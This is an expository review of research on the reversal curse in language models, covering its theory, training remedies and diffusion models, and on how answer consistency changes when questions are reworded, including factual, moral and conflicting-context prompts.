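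Recalling facts while reasoning can also introduce errors. On one set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact they could verify in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions make mistakes more likely in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller effect remained when they compared different attempts at the same question. A model checking candidates would face the same risk, because it could accept the wrong person if it misremembered who that person's mother was.

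Their experiments did not separate reverse questions from other questions, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's improvement comes from candidate checking and how much from extra computation or related facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four reasoning models did not by default reason in the way that best helped them recall facts, and that further training could improve this.

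### Models released in 2026

The newest models in Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, were released in late 2025. A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no reversal test of a model released that year. Seo and Lim's paper appeared that month, but the models they tested were older and much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Asking a new model to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is a poor test of whether it can reverse a fact. The example has circulated widely since 2023, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints both questions. A recent model's training data probably includes the pair many times in both orders, so the model could answer correctly without reversing anything.

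## Why does training in one direction leave out the other?

The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is that training does not adjust the weights needed for the reverse prediction, because the training objective has no term for that prediction. For each text, training calculates the gradient, which is a list of how much a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, leaving unchanged any weight that had no effect on it.

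Jeon and colleagues work this out for a model with a single layer. Its associations sit in a table $Y$, whose entry $Y_{B,A}$ is the support that token A in the context gives to B as the next token. Suppose the model reads a text in which A comes before B. Let $p(B)$ be the probability it gives to B, $\beta_A$ the share of its attention that goes to A, and $\mathcal{L}$ the prediction error. Then

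$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\beta_A\,(1-p(B)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,A}} = \beta_A\,p(C) \;\;(C \neq B), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,B}} = 0 \;\;(\text{every } C)$$

Training moves each entry against its derivative, so the link from A to B grows and the links from A to other tokens shrink. The derivatives for links that start from B are zero because B is not yet in the context when the model predicts it. Those links include $Y_{A,B}$, which the model would need to answer a reverse question.

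Zhu and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics* (2024). As Jeon and colleagues summarise it, the proof concerns a one-layer model that starts with its weights at zero and learns three-token sequences of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 for a forward question, but for an unseen reverse question it never rises above that of a random guess from the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues call the cause "weight asymmetry", meaning that the weight from A to B can be strong without the weight from B to A being strong.

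This can't be the whole explanation, because models learn many things without being trained on them directly. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for example, answered forward questions whose wording did not appear in the training texts. Each weight in a large network affects many predictions, so training on one sentence also changes the probabilities of many others. A full explanation must account for why learning "A is B" carries over to new wordings but not to the reverse.

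### A model small enough to solve

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a model so simple that its final weights follow from a formula. Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and David. The model reads a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and has to produce "Bob". It always gives equal attention to the two words, and training adjusts only a matrix $W$, which the model stores as the product of two other matrices. The scores of the candidate answers for a name $s$ and a relation $r$ are

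$$\text{scores}(s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_r$ are the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the two words. The vector for each name, and for the word "husband", selects its own column of $W$. The model therefore answers a question by adding two columns and choosing the candidate with the highest total.

Many different matrices would fit the training facts, and Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem to determine which one training favours. If gradient descent gets the error low enough, the proportions of $W$ approach those of the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give every right answer a lead of at least 1 over every wrong one. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows repeat a few simple patterns.

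For two couples, and training only on who each woman's husband is, their conditions give this matrix:

| Candidate answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | David | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| David | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Adding the columns for "Alice" and "husband" gives Bob 0.75 and everyone else −0.25, so the model answers correctly. The forward facts are in the lower left block, where the women's columns meet the men's rows. Reverse facts would have to be in the upper right block, where the men's columns meet the women's rows. That block is all zeros because no training question uses the men's columns, and nonzero entries there would only make the matrix larger.

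A reverse question also needs a vector for "wife", a word that never appears in training. Ma and colleagues assume that this vector is the negative of the one for "husband", so its column is the "husband" column with the signs switched. When asked for Bob's wife, the model then gives Alice and Carol 0.17 each and the two men −0.17 each. It can rule out the men but can't choose between the two women. Their first theorem shows that the same tie occurs with any number of couples.

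They then add sentences that seem useless, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", for all four people. The relation "name" gets a vector of zeros, on the reasoning that going from wife to husband and back again leads to the person one started with. The matrix becomes, to two decimal places:

| Candidate answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | David | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
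| Carol | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| David | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

When asked for Bob's wife, the model now scores Alice 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and David −1.14. The correct answer scores highest, although no training example had "Bob" as the input and "Alice" as the output. A second theorem extends this result to any number of couples.

The reason lies in the preference for a small nuclear norm. Consider just the four entries that connect Alice and Bob. The forward fact calls for a high entry from Alice to Bob, and the name sentences call for high entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. The entry from Bob to Alice is free. In a simplified version with 1 for each high entry, the norm is about 2.24 if the free entry is 0, but only 2 if it is also 1:

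$$\left\| \begin{matrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{matrix} \right\|_* = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24, \qquad \left\| \begin{matrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{matrix} \right\|_* = 2$$

Filling in the missing direction therefore makes the matrix simpler. In the full solution, the entry for that direction rises less than the others because "Bob" must still be the answer to the question about Bob's name.

The result depends on the model storing $W$ as a product of two matrices. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, do this. If training adjusted $W$ directly, it would favour a small sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 with the zero and 4 without it, so training would keep the zero, and Alice and Carol would still tie.

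The theory also depends heavily on its assumption about "wife". If "wife" had an unrelated vector of its own, its column would stay at zero, since training never uses it. The model would then rely only on the column for "Bob" and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that, in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". A pretrained model may well represent "husband" and "wife" as near opposites, but the theory assumes this and does not explain how a model learns it.

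The second matrix links the members of each couple to each other, and its "husband" column adds 1 for every man and subtracts 1 for every woman. Reverse questions work without anything that looks like a rule about husbands and wives, because the name selects the couple and the relation selects the sex.

### The same idea in a real model

Ma and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten couples, and the weights matched the theory's predictions. They then fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. Even with sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" added to the forward facts, the model never learned to reverse them. It answered questions like "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" about 60% of the time.

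Another version did work. It replaced the sentences about the women's names with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", kept "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated each forward fact six times in the form "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". The model then named the right wife for nearly 50% of the husbands, and did about as well with parents and children. After training on forward facts alone, it scored zero on both tasks.

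The two versions are mathematically equivalent in the one-layer model, so the theory doesn't explain why one fails and the other succeeds. The successful version is also a somewhat different task. Its training sentences refer to one man both as "Bob" and as "Alice's husband", but the model learns who his wife is only from sentences that call him "Alice's husband". The test then checks whether it can name Bob's wife.

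The model's success on reverse questions depended heavily on the length of the names. It answered nearly 100% of them when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10% when they were three-token names such as "Catalina". The one-layer theory treats every name as one token, so it fits the single-token case best.

The effect of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and so favours a low nuclear norm, gives the theory some support. Reverse accuracy was 12% with the weakest weight decay, 55% in the middle of the range and 33% with the strongest. But the experiment was small, and the researchers had the model see all the sentences about a couple in the same training step, which would rarely happen with ordinary text.

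### Concepts and names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also found that names contribute to the reversal curse. They first trained transformers on facts without names. Each person and each relation had a single vector, so the models never had to recognise someone from a string of tokens. For one group of entities, the training data gave every fact in both directions, so that the models could learn how the relations reverse. For a separate group, it gave each fact in only one direction, and they tested the models on the other.

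They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks all the candidates from most to least likely, and the score is 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a right answer in second place scores 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions, and it would be close to zero for a model guessing among thousands of entities.

The transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on their depth and the number of entities. Even one-layer models did well, and most models did better with more entities to learn from. The scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report each model's best test result from any point in a very long training run. But they are still far above chance, and the models learned from left to right with an ordinary objective.

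They then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and left the facts unchanged. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth. The training data still showed both directions for tens of thousands of entities, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure.

Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The first is that a transformer may represent the same entity inconsistently. When a model reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of her. When it predicts "Mary Stone" as someone's wife, its upper layers form a representation of her. If the two representations are not linked, the model cannot use a fact it learned with her as the answer when she is the subject of a question.

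They call the other cause entanglement, meaning that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about others. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. If the model learns about both in one step of size $\eta$, the representation of the first person changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

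The first term is the change that would reduce the error for $a$. The second adds the change meant for $b$, scaled by how much the two patterns overlap. If two people have similar names, information about one therefore gets mixed into the representation of the other, and each further layer can add to the distortion.

To test for inconsistency, Wang and Sun had the model predict the vector that its own lower layers would form on reading the answer's name, instead of the name's tokens. This is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a model predicts representations instead of raw data. The design forces an entity to have the same representation as subject and as answer. A small model of this kind, with one layer for recognising names and one for processing facts, scored 0.86 on reversal.

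The design did worse as the network got deeper. With three layers for names and eighteen for facts, the score was 0.23. It also did worse when more people shared a first name or surname, and some of the deeper models fell almost to zero when each name token belonged to 20 people. We would expect both results from entanglement. Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing part of the recognition stage with a memory layer, which can give each name a separate slot, helped much more, although it added almost no parameters compared with the wider version.

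A memory layer on its own did not help a model that still predicted names token by token. Entanglement therefore can't be the main obstacle in these experiments, since removing it helped only once the representations were consistent. But the evidence for inconsistency is indirect. Wang and Sun made reversal possible by forcing the two representations of an entity to match and changing the training objective, but they did not compare those representations inside an ordinary commercial model.

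Their remedy also relies heavily on its designers, who had to know where in the network an entity's representation would form. The memory layer works because every name in their data belongs to exactly one entity and every entity has exactly one name. They warn that the layer would interfere where two names refer to the same thing. A model built like this might correctly reverse facts about Superman and still store them separately from facts about Clark Kent.

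Reversal also matters for reasoning. Suppose a model has learned that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z. It can add the numbers and link 8 to Z, but to answer a question about Z it has to go from Z to 8. The repaired design did fairly well on this, scoring 0.72, while ordinary transformers failed.

### A rule or a missing direction

Training can get a model to answer reverse questions in two ways. It can teach the model a rule for reversing facts that appear in only one order, or it can present each fact in both orders.

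Ordinary training does not seem to teach the rule even when examples are plentiful. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) paired entities with made-up names such as "a12 a64" and trained a model on all the pairs in one direction and half of them in the other. The model scored zero on the remaining half. Wang and Sun's models with two-token names failed the same way, and only their models without names clearly learned the rule from examples.

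Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Names have to stay intact for this to work well, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother 's Tom Cruise". The parent now comes first, so the usual objective also trains the model to predict the child from the parent. On the paired entities, accuracy rose from zero to 100%. Reversing word by word gave 95.8% for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names, apparently because the model had trouble converting a backwards name into a forwards one.

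One version of the method cuts training texts into random pieces and reverses the order of the pieces. Researchers tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the training text put the name first, the model's accuracy at producing the name from the description rose from 0% to 99%. When the text put the description first, its accuracy at producing the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%. The gains were much smaller when the researchers used the method to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text. Given ten tries, that model named the celebrity child of a given parent 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained without reversal using the same amount of computation.

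This method mostly supplies the missing direction. The model still has to generalise from backwards text to normal questions, but the backwards text already contains the link it needs. A test on invented biographies shows how closely the model's success follows the order of its training text. After training with names kept intact, the model gave the person's full name 99% of the time when it had all six facts from the biography, but almost never when it had only the date of birth. It also almost never gave the surname when asked for only that. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that it needed to produce the first name before the surname.

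Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, changed the training objective but not the training text. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a blank using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on name-first sentences about the invented celebrities. Both scored 0% on reverse questions after next-token training, while after blank filling the smaller model scored 88% and the larger 74%. Adapting Llama models to learn in a similar way raised their reverse accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

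The comparison within GLM is valuable because the starting weights and the facts were the same. When the blank covers "Daphne Barrington" and the rest of the sentence is visible, the objective trains the model to produce her name from her description, a direction the text itself does not supply. Seeing both sides of a blank is not always enough, however, as Golovneva and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li found no such benefit in models like BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words.

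**Masked diffusion.** A masked diffusion model writes by gradually filling in a row of blanks, in any order. It learns by restoring randomly hidden words. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and three autoregressive ones on facts about parents and children stated in one direction. The diffusion models answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly, and the autoregressive models 0.5% to 16%. Qwen-3.5, an autoregressive model designed for reasoning, scored at most 3%, but answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room to reason.

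Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to produce A from B when the blank comes before B. In the reverse question, the blank comes after B. Jeon and colleagues argue that practice with the blank in the first position does not necessarily help the model fill it in the second.

Their explanation separates the link a model stores between two tokens from the attention it uses to retrieve that link. In a one-layer diffusion model, a token B at position $j$ adds $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$ to the score of A for a blank at position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on position, but the stored link $Y_{A,B}$ does not, provided that the model uses position only to compute attention. Training on the forward sentence strengthens the stored link, and the model can use it to answer the reverse question if the attention weight from the blank to B is still large enough.

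They tested this by changing only how one-layer models encode position. All the versions answered at least 97% of forward questions. For sequences of ten tokens, the reverse scores were as follows:

| How the model encodes position | Effect on the stored link and attention | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | Position changes what each token contributes | 11.5% |
| RoPE | Position changes only attention, in a complicated way | 43.1% |
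| ALiBi | Position only adds a fixed amount to attention | 99.8% |

An autoregressive model of similar size scored zero. The theory predicts this ordering, although the result comes from tiny models and artificial sequences. In one of the large diffusion models, forward training also steadily raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, as it should if both questions draw on the same stored link.

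Here, a diffusion model reuses an association between two tokens, not a rule about converse relations. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how a model learns that "parent" is the converse of "child", or when it might reverse facts that it shouldn't. The model could use a link from Bob to Alice just as easily to answer who Bob's child is as who his parent is, so something else in the model has to distinguish the two relations.

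### A limit of the architecture?

The reversal curse is not inevitable in transformers. GLM lost it when the training objective changed. A small Llama model partly overcame it even though it still predicted the next token from left to right and its training text contained no reversed facts. Wang and Sun's transformers learned to reverse facts when they worked with entities instead of names.

The architecture still matters. Jeon and colleagues changed reverse accuracy almost from one extreme to the other by altering how a diffusion model encodes position, and in Ma and colleagues' theory the result depends on whether the model stores its weights as one matrix or as a product of two. The curse seems to come from a combination of left-to-right prediction, text that gives a fact in only one order, and names that span several tokens. Changing any of these can weaken it, but the changes that work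 best on realistic text supply the missing direction.

This makes it harder to say what a repaired model has learned. It could have one stored fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or two separate links that happen to agree. High scores in both directions are compatible with either. Coda-Forno and colleagues have studied this question. In Ma and colleagues' solved example, where every weight is visible, the links from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Alice are separate entries in the matrix, even though training on one helped to raise the other.

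## How much do answers change when the question is reworded?

Researchers measure the effect of rewording by a model's paraphrase consistency, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer to two wordings of one question. A missing reverse link can't explain why an answer changes when only the wording of the question does.

Paraphrase consistency means little without accuracy. A model that answered "Paris" to every question would score 100%. Nor does accuracy determine consistency. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two wordings. Its two answers could agree anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time, depending on where the errors fall:

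| Where the errors fall | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On different questions | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Independently of each other | 64% | 32% | 4% | 64% to 68% |
| On the same questions, with different wrong answers | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| On the same questions, with the same wrong answers | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

If a model's accuracy is $a$ on both wordings, and $a$ is at least one half, its answers must agree at least $2a - 1$ of the time. That minimum is 60% for a model that is 80% accurate and 90% for one that is 95% accurate, so a model can become more consistent by becoming more accurate. When both answers are wrong, a model that repeats the same answer may have learned something false, while one that gives two different answers is probably guessing.

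### Asking the same question twice

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. To measure the effect of rewording, researchers therefore need to know how often the answer changes when the same wording is asked again.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this control into a test of models that evaluate text. One of their four tasks asks whether a statement is true, in wordings such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each model judged each item four times, twice in each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is then

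$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

For example, if a model gave the same answer 95% of the time when a question was repeated word for word and 88% of the time when it was reworded, rewording would account for 7 of the 12 points of disagreement.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models from six providers on four tasks. Rewording the question reduced agreement between a model's answers on all four, but only two of the reductions were large enough to pass their threshold for a practically meaningful effect. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, came when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. A five-point scale leaves more room for inconsistent answers, but this task still showed the largest effect when they reduced the scale to two values.

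The subtraction doesn't work for very erratic models. If a model answered at random, its answers would match as rarely when a question was repeated as when it was reworded, so rewording would seem to have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where agreement between repeats is below 90%.

Another option is to switch off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Any change in the answer then comes from the wording. But if two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change in wording can change which one the model gives, and the test will make a slight shift in probability look like a large one.

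Researchers also need to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which one instruction swapped the meanings of the two answers. The swap made every model look less consistent than it was.

Rewording can also mislead researchers who are studying other effects of a prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see how the answer changes. Of 14 effects that were statistically significant when compared with repeated sampling, 12 were not significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons also used different statistics, so the paraphrases may not explain the whole difference.

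### Consistency on factual questions

The measurement goes back to ParaRel, a benchmark that Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It has several equivalent fill-in-the-blank patterns for each of 38 relations, 328 patterns in total. ParaRel measures consistency only for relations with one correct answer (*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, 2023), since otherwise a model could give two different answers and be right both times. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT and two of its successors were generally inconsistent. The successors were no more consistent than BERT, although they did better on other tasks.

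A single consistency score doesn't show whether a model mostly gives one answer or splits its answers between two. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, therefore sorted a model's knowledge of each question into five categories. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each question, collected 100 answers, and used a series of statistical tests to decide which options the model chose more often than the rest. The table shows what each category could look like for a question with three options, of which A is correct.

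| Category | Pattern | Example (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | A is ahead | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Conflicting correct | A and one other option share the lead | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Absent | No option is ahead, or most responses are invalid | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| Conflicting wrong | B and C share the lead | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Consistent wrong | B or C is ahead | 20 / 60 / 20 |

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on medical and general questions. The models gave consistent answers, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. When the answers conflicted, the correct one was usually among the most common.

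The label "consistent" is lenient, since it allows a model to give another answer 40% of the time. The method also pools the paraphrases, so it can't distinguish answers that depend on the wording from answers that vary regardless of it. A split of 45 to 45 could mean that half the wordings always produce A and the other half always produce B, or that every wording produces either answer about equally often.

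Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, looked for questions that a model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. They trained a small model to write paraphrases and rewarded it when a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, as judged by another model, but led to a wrong answer. They switched off randomness in the models answering the questions. The table gives results for SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording.

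| Model | Correct in the original wording | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

Users would normally see lower failure rates, because the instructions for writing the paraphrases encouraged confusing styles, including double negatives and archaic language. The figures also count right answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that became right. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky and would tend to disappear with any rewording.

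Some paraphrases may also have changed the question's meaning. On another dataset, TruthfulQA, the judging model accepted 87% of the paraphrases as equivalent, while human annotators accepted 83% of a sample. This matters most for GPT-5, since a few bad paraphrases could account for much of its 6% error rate on that dataset.

Some questions must be much more sensitive to rewording than others. At least one of five paraphrases misled GPT-5 on 26% of the questions, whereas the figure would be about 41% if every paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of misleading it. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the paraphrases that caused errors were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that didn't, so neither property explains the difference.

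Milder rewording can also change a model's answers. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer up to eight paraphrases of each question. The model had written the paraphrases itself, and most stayed close to the original. It answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 40.8% of the questions, but all of them for only 10.8%. Asking each question once would have shown that the model was right about a quarter of the time, but not how much its correct answers depended on the wording.

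### Training on many wordings

A model may depend on the wording of a question because it learned the fact from text with little variety. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this with invented biographies in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, the project that later produced their reversal experiments. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* as evidence that varied paraphrases make a fact usable beyond simple recall, and they test the idea on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

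Researchers fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". In one condition, the training data repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it contained 24 varied examples, including restatements, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

The researchers then asked new questions and graded each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy counts only answers that properly answer the question. Lenient accuracy also counts answers that state the relevant fact without properly answering the question. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. "It melts below −10 °C" is correct only under the lenient standard, while "No, the cold would melt it" is correct under both. A large gap between the two scores means the model can repeat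 the fact but often can't use it.

After training on a repeated statement, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 to 4 points, but longer training on the repeated statement didn't have the same effect. The improvement didn't depend on showing the model how to apply the fact, since 24 different prompts that only asked it to recall or restate the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

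Models trained on a repeated statement did well on questions that asked for the fact in new words. Most of this gap came from questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with something else, so the gap does not measure paraphrase consistency.

Varied training also helped the model retain earlier facts as it learned new ones. After the 4-billion-parameter model had learned 20 facts one after another, its strict accuracy on the first 19 was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. In a further experiment, retention depended on how the later facts were taught, and the way the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference. Repeated statements changed the weights more overall, so varied examples may have preserved the earlier facts partly by changing the weights less.

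Forgetting was often incomplete. Training on a fact had raised the log probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating it. For facts that the model could no longer use to answer any question, a median of 69% of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model learned later. This suggests a failure of retrieval, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the right answers could be recovered.

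Training on paraphrased questions can also make answers more consistent. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions reworded by their paraphrase writer, each paired with the correct answer. On a test reworded by the same paraphrase writer, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording rose from 10.8% to 19.1%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 40.8% to 35.9%. The model seems to have become more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes, without learning many new facts.

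Varying the wording of facts in the training data does not fix the reversal curse, as the experiments with invented celebrities and biographies showed. This is probably because paraphrases that keep a fact in the same order train the model to recall it only in that order.

### Moral judgements

Rewording can change a model's opinions as well as its factual answers, and there may be no correct opinion to check against. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested moral judgements using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in the original posts and in altered versions.

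Small edits to a dilemma, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. The models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of the dilemmas even when the text stayed the same, so these edits had little effect beyond chance. The edits also changed minor details rather than phrasing, so they are an imperfect test of paraphrase consistency.

Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary, and another described the narrator in the third person as "the main person". Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the story.

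As with factual questions, some verdicts changed much more easily than others. The less consistent a model was on the original dilemma, the more likely it was to change its verdict on an altered version, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the most likely to change.

A model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on moral argument made a model less sensitive to the order of the options. In highly ambiguous scenarios, reversing the order changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But training barely changed the results of another test, in which each side told the story in turn. The model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards.

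People's moral judgements also shift with the wording and order of scenarios, according to studies cited in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which describes it as unsettled whether the effect is larger in models. Inconsistency on a moral question therefore doesn't by itself distinguish a model from people.

### When a different answer is reasonable

Two wordings can describe the same events but give a reader different information. A first-person narrator, for example, has an interest in how the story comes across, and a careful reader might allow for that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat the point of view as a clue to the social situation. If so, some of the changed verdicts could be sensible, but we can't tell which ones from the flip rate alone.

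Another of their changes is a clearer case. They added an admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and the models then blamed the narrator more. The conflict is the same, but the admission is evidence about the narrator, so ignoring it would not make a model's judgment any better.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found much larger effects when the prompt contains a false statement. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can follow the prompt and answer "London", or rely on what it learned in training and answer "Warsaw". The researchers kept the false statement and changed only the question's wording, testing five versions on 31 models.

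Phrasing alone changed the models' reliance on memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points, according to the abstract, but the full results include a change of 95 points. Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital with the question-and-answer wording, but preferred it 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Without a false statement in the prompt, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so the changed answer doesn't mean that the model was unsure about the capital of Poland. The rewording changed whether the models relied on the statement or on their training data, and the prompt doesn't make clear which they should use. A question straight after a statement looks like a reading test, where "London" is the expected answer, while "Of course" suggests that something well known is coming.

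But the hint in "Of course" can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-14B still preferred the real capital 71% of the time when the researchers had it continue "The capital of Poland is" after the false statement. A useful follow-up would be to specify in the prompt whether the answer should come from the text or from general knowledge. The swings should disappear if they came from ambiguity in the original prompts, and remain if the models are responding to phrasing that should make no difference.

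A model can also be too consistent. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test that changes a few words in a moral scenario to alter its meaning considerably. A model that gave both versions the same rating would look stable, but it would have missed the change in meaning.

### Larger and newer models

The newest models in these studies often answer reworded questions more consistently than older ones, but size alone doesn't reliably predict consistency. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, larger models within each family had more "consistent correct" knowledge, but that category also requires accuracy, so the larger models may just have known more. The older study *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) likewise found that accuracy and paraphrase consistency rose together when RoBERTa, one of BERT's successors,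 was trained on more data.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured agreement separately from accuracy and found that the number of parameters did not predict stability within a model family. Yu and colleagues' results also show little benefit from size. On TruthfulQA, a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B wrong on 48.0% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-32B wrong on 48.4%.

GPT-5's lower error rates are the best evidence of improvement in newer models, although its higher accuracy probably accounts for part of its advantage. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found a similar contrast when yes-or-no questions were rephrased: Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", while the older Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split. These models differ in size, training and release date, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made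 the newer ones steadier.

Larger models can be more sensitive to phrasing when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests of the Pythia family, the gap between the most and least favourable wordings was 22.6 points for the smallest model and 89.8 for the largest. The smallest model had learned fewer facts, so there were fewer that a change of wording could elicit.

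## How much do answers change when the language changes?

Translating a question can change a model's answers more than rewording it does. Names may change along with the other words, and the model may have learned about the subject from different texts in each language. Some differences between the answers are mistakes in the language the model handles worse. Others arise on questions that have several acceptable answers, or no answer that everyone accepts.

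### Agreement and accuracy

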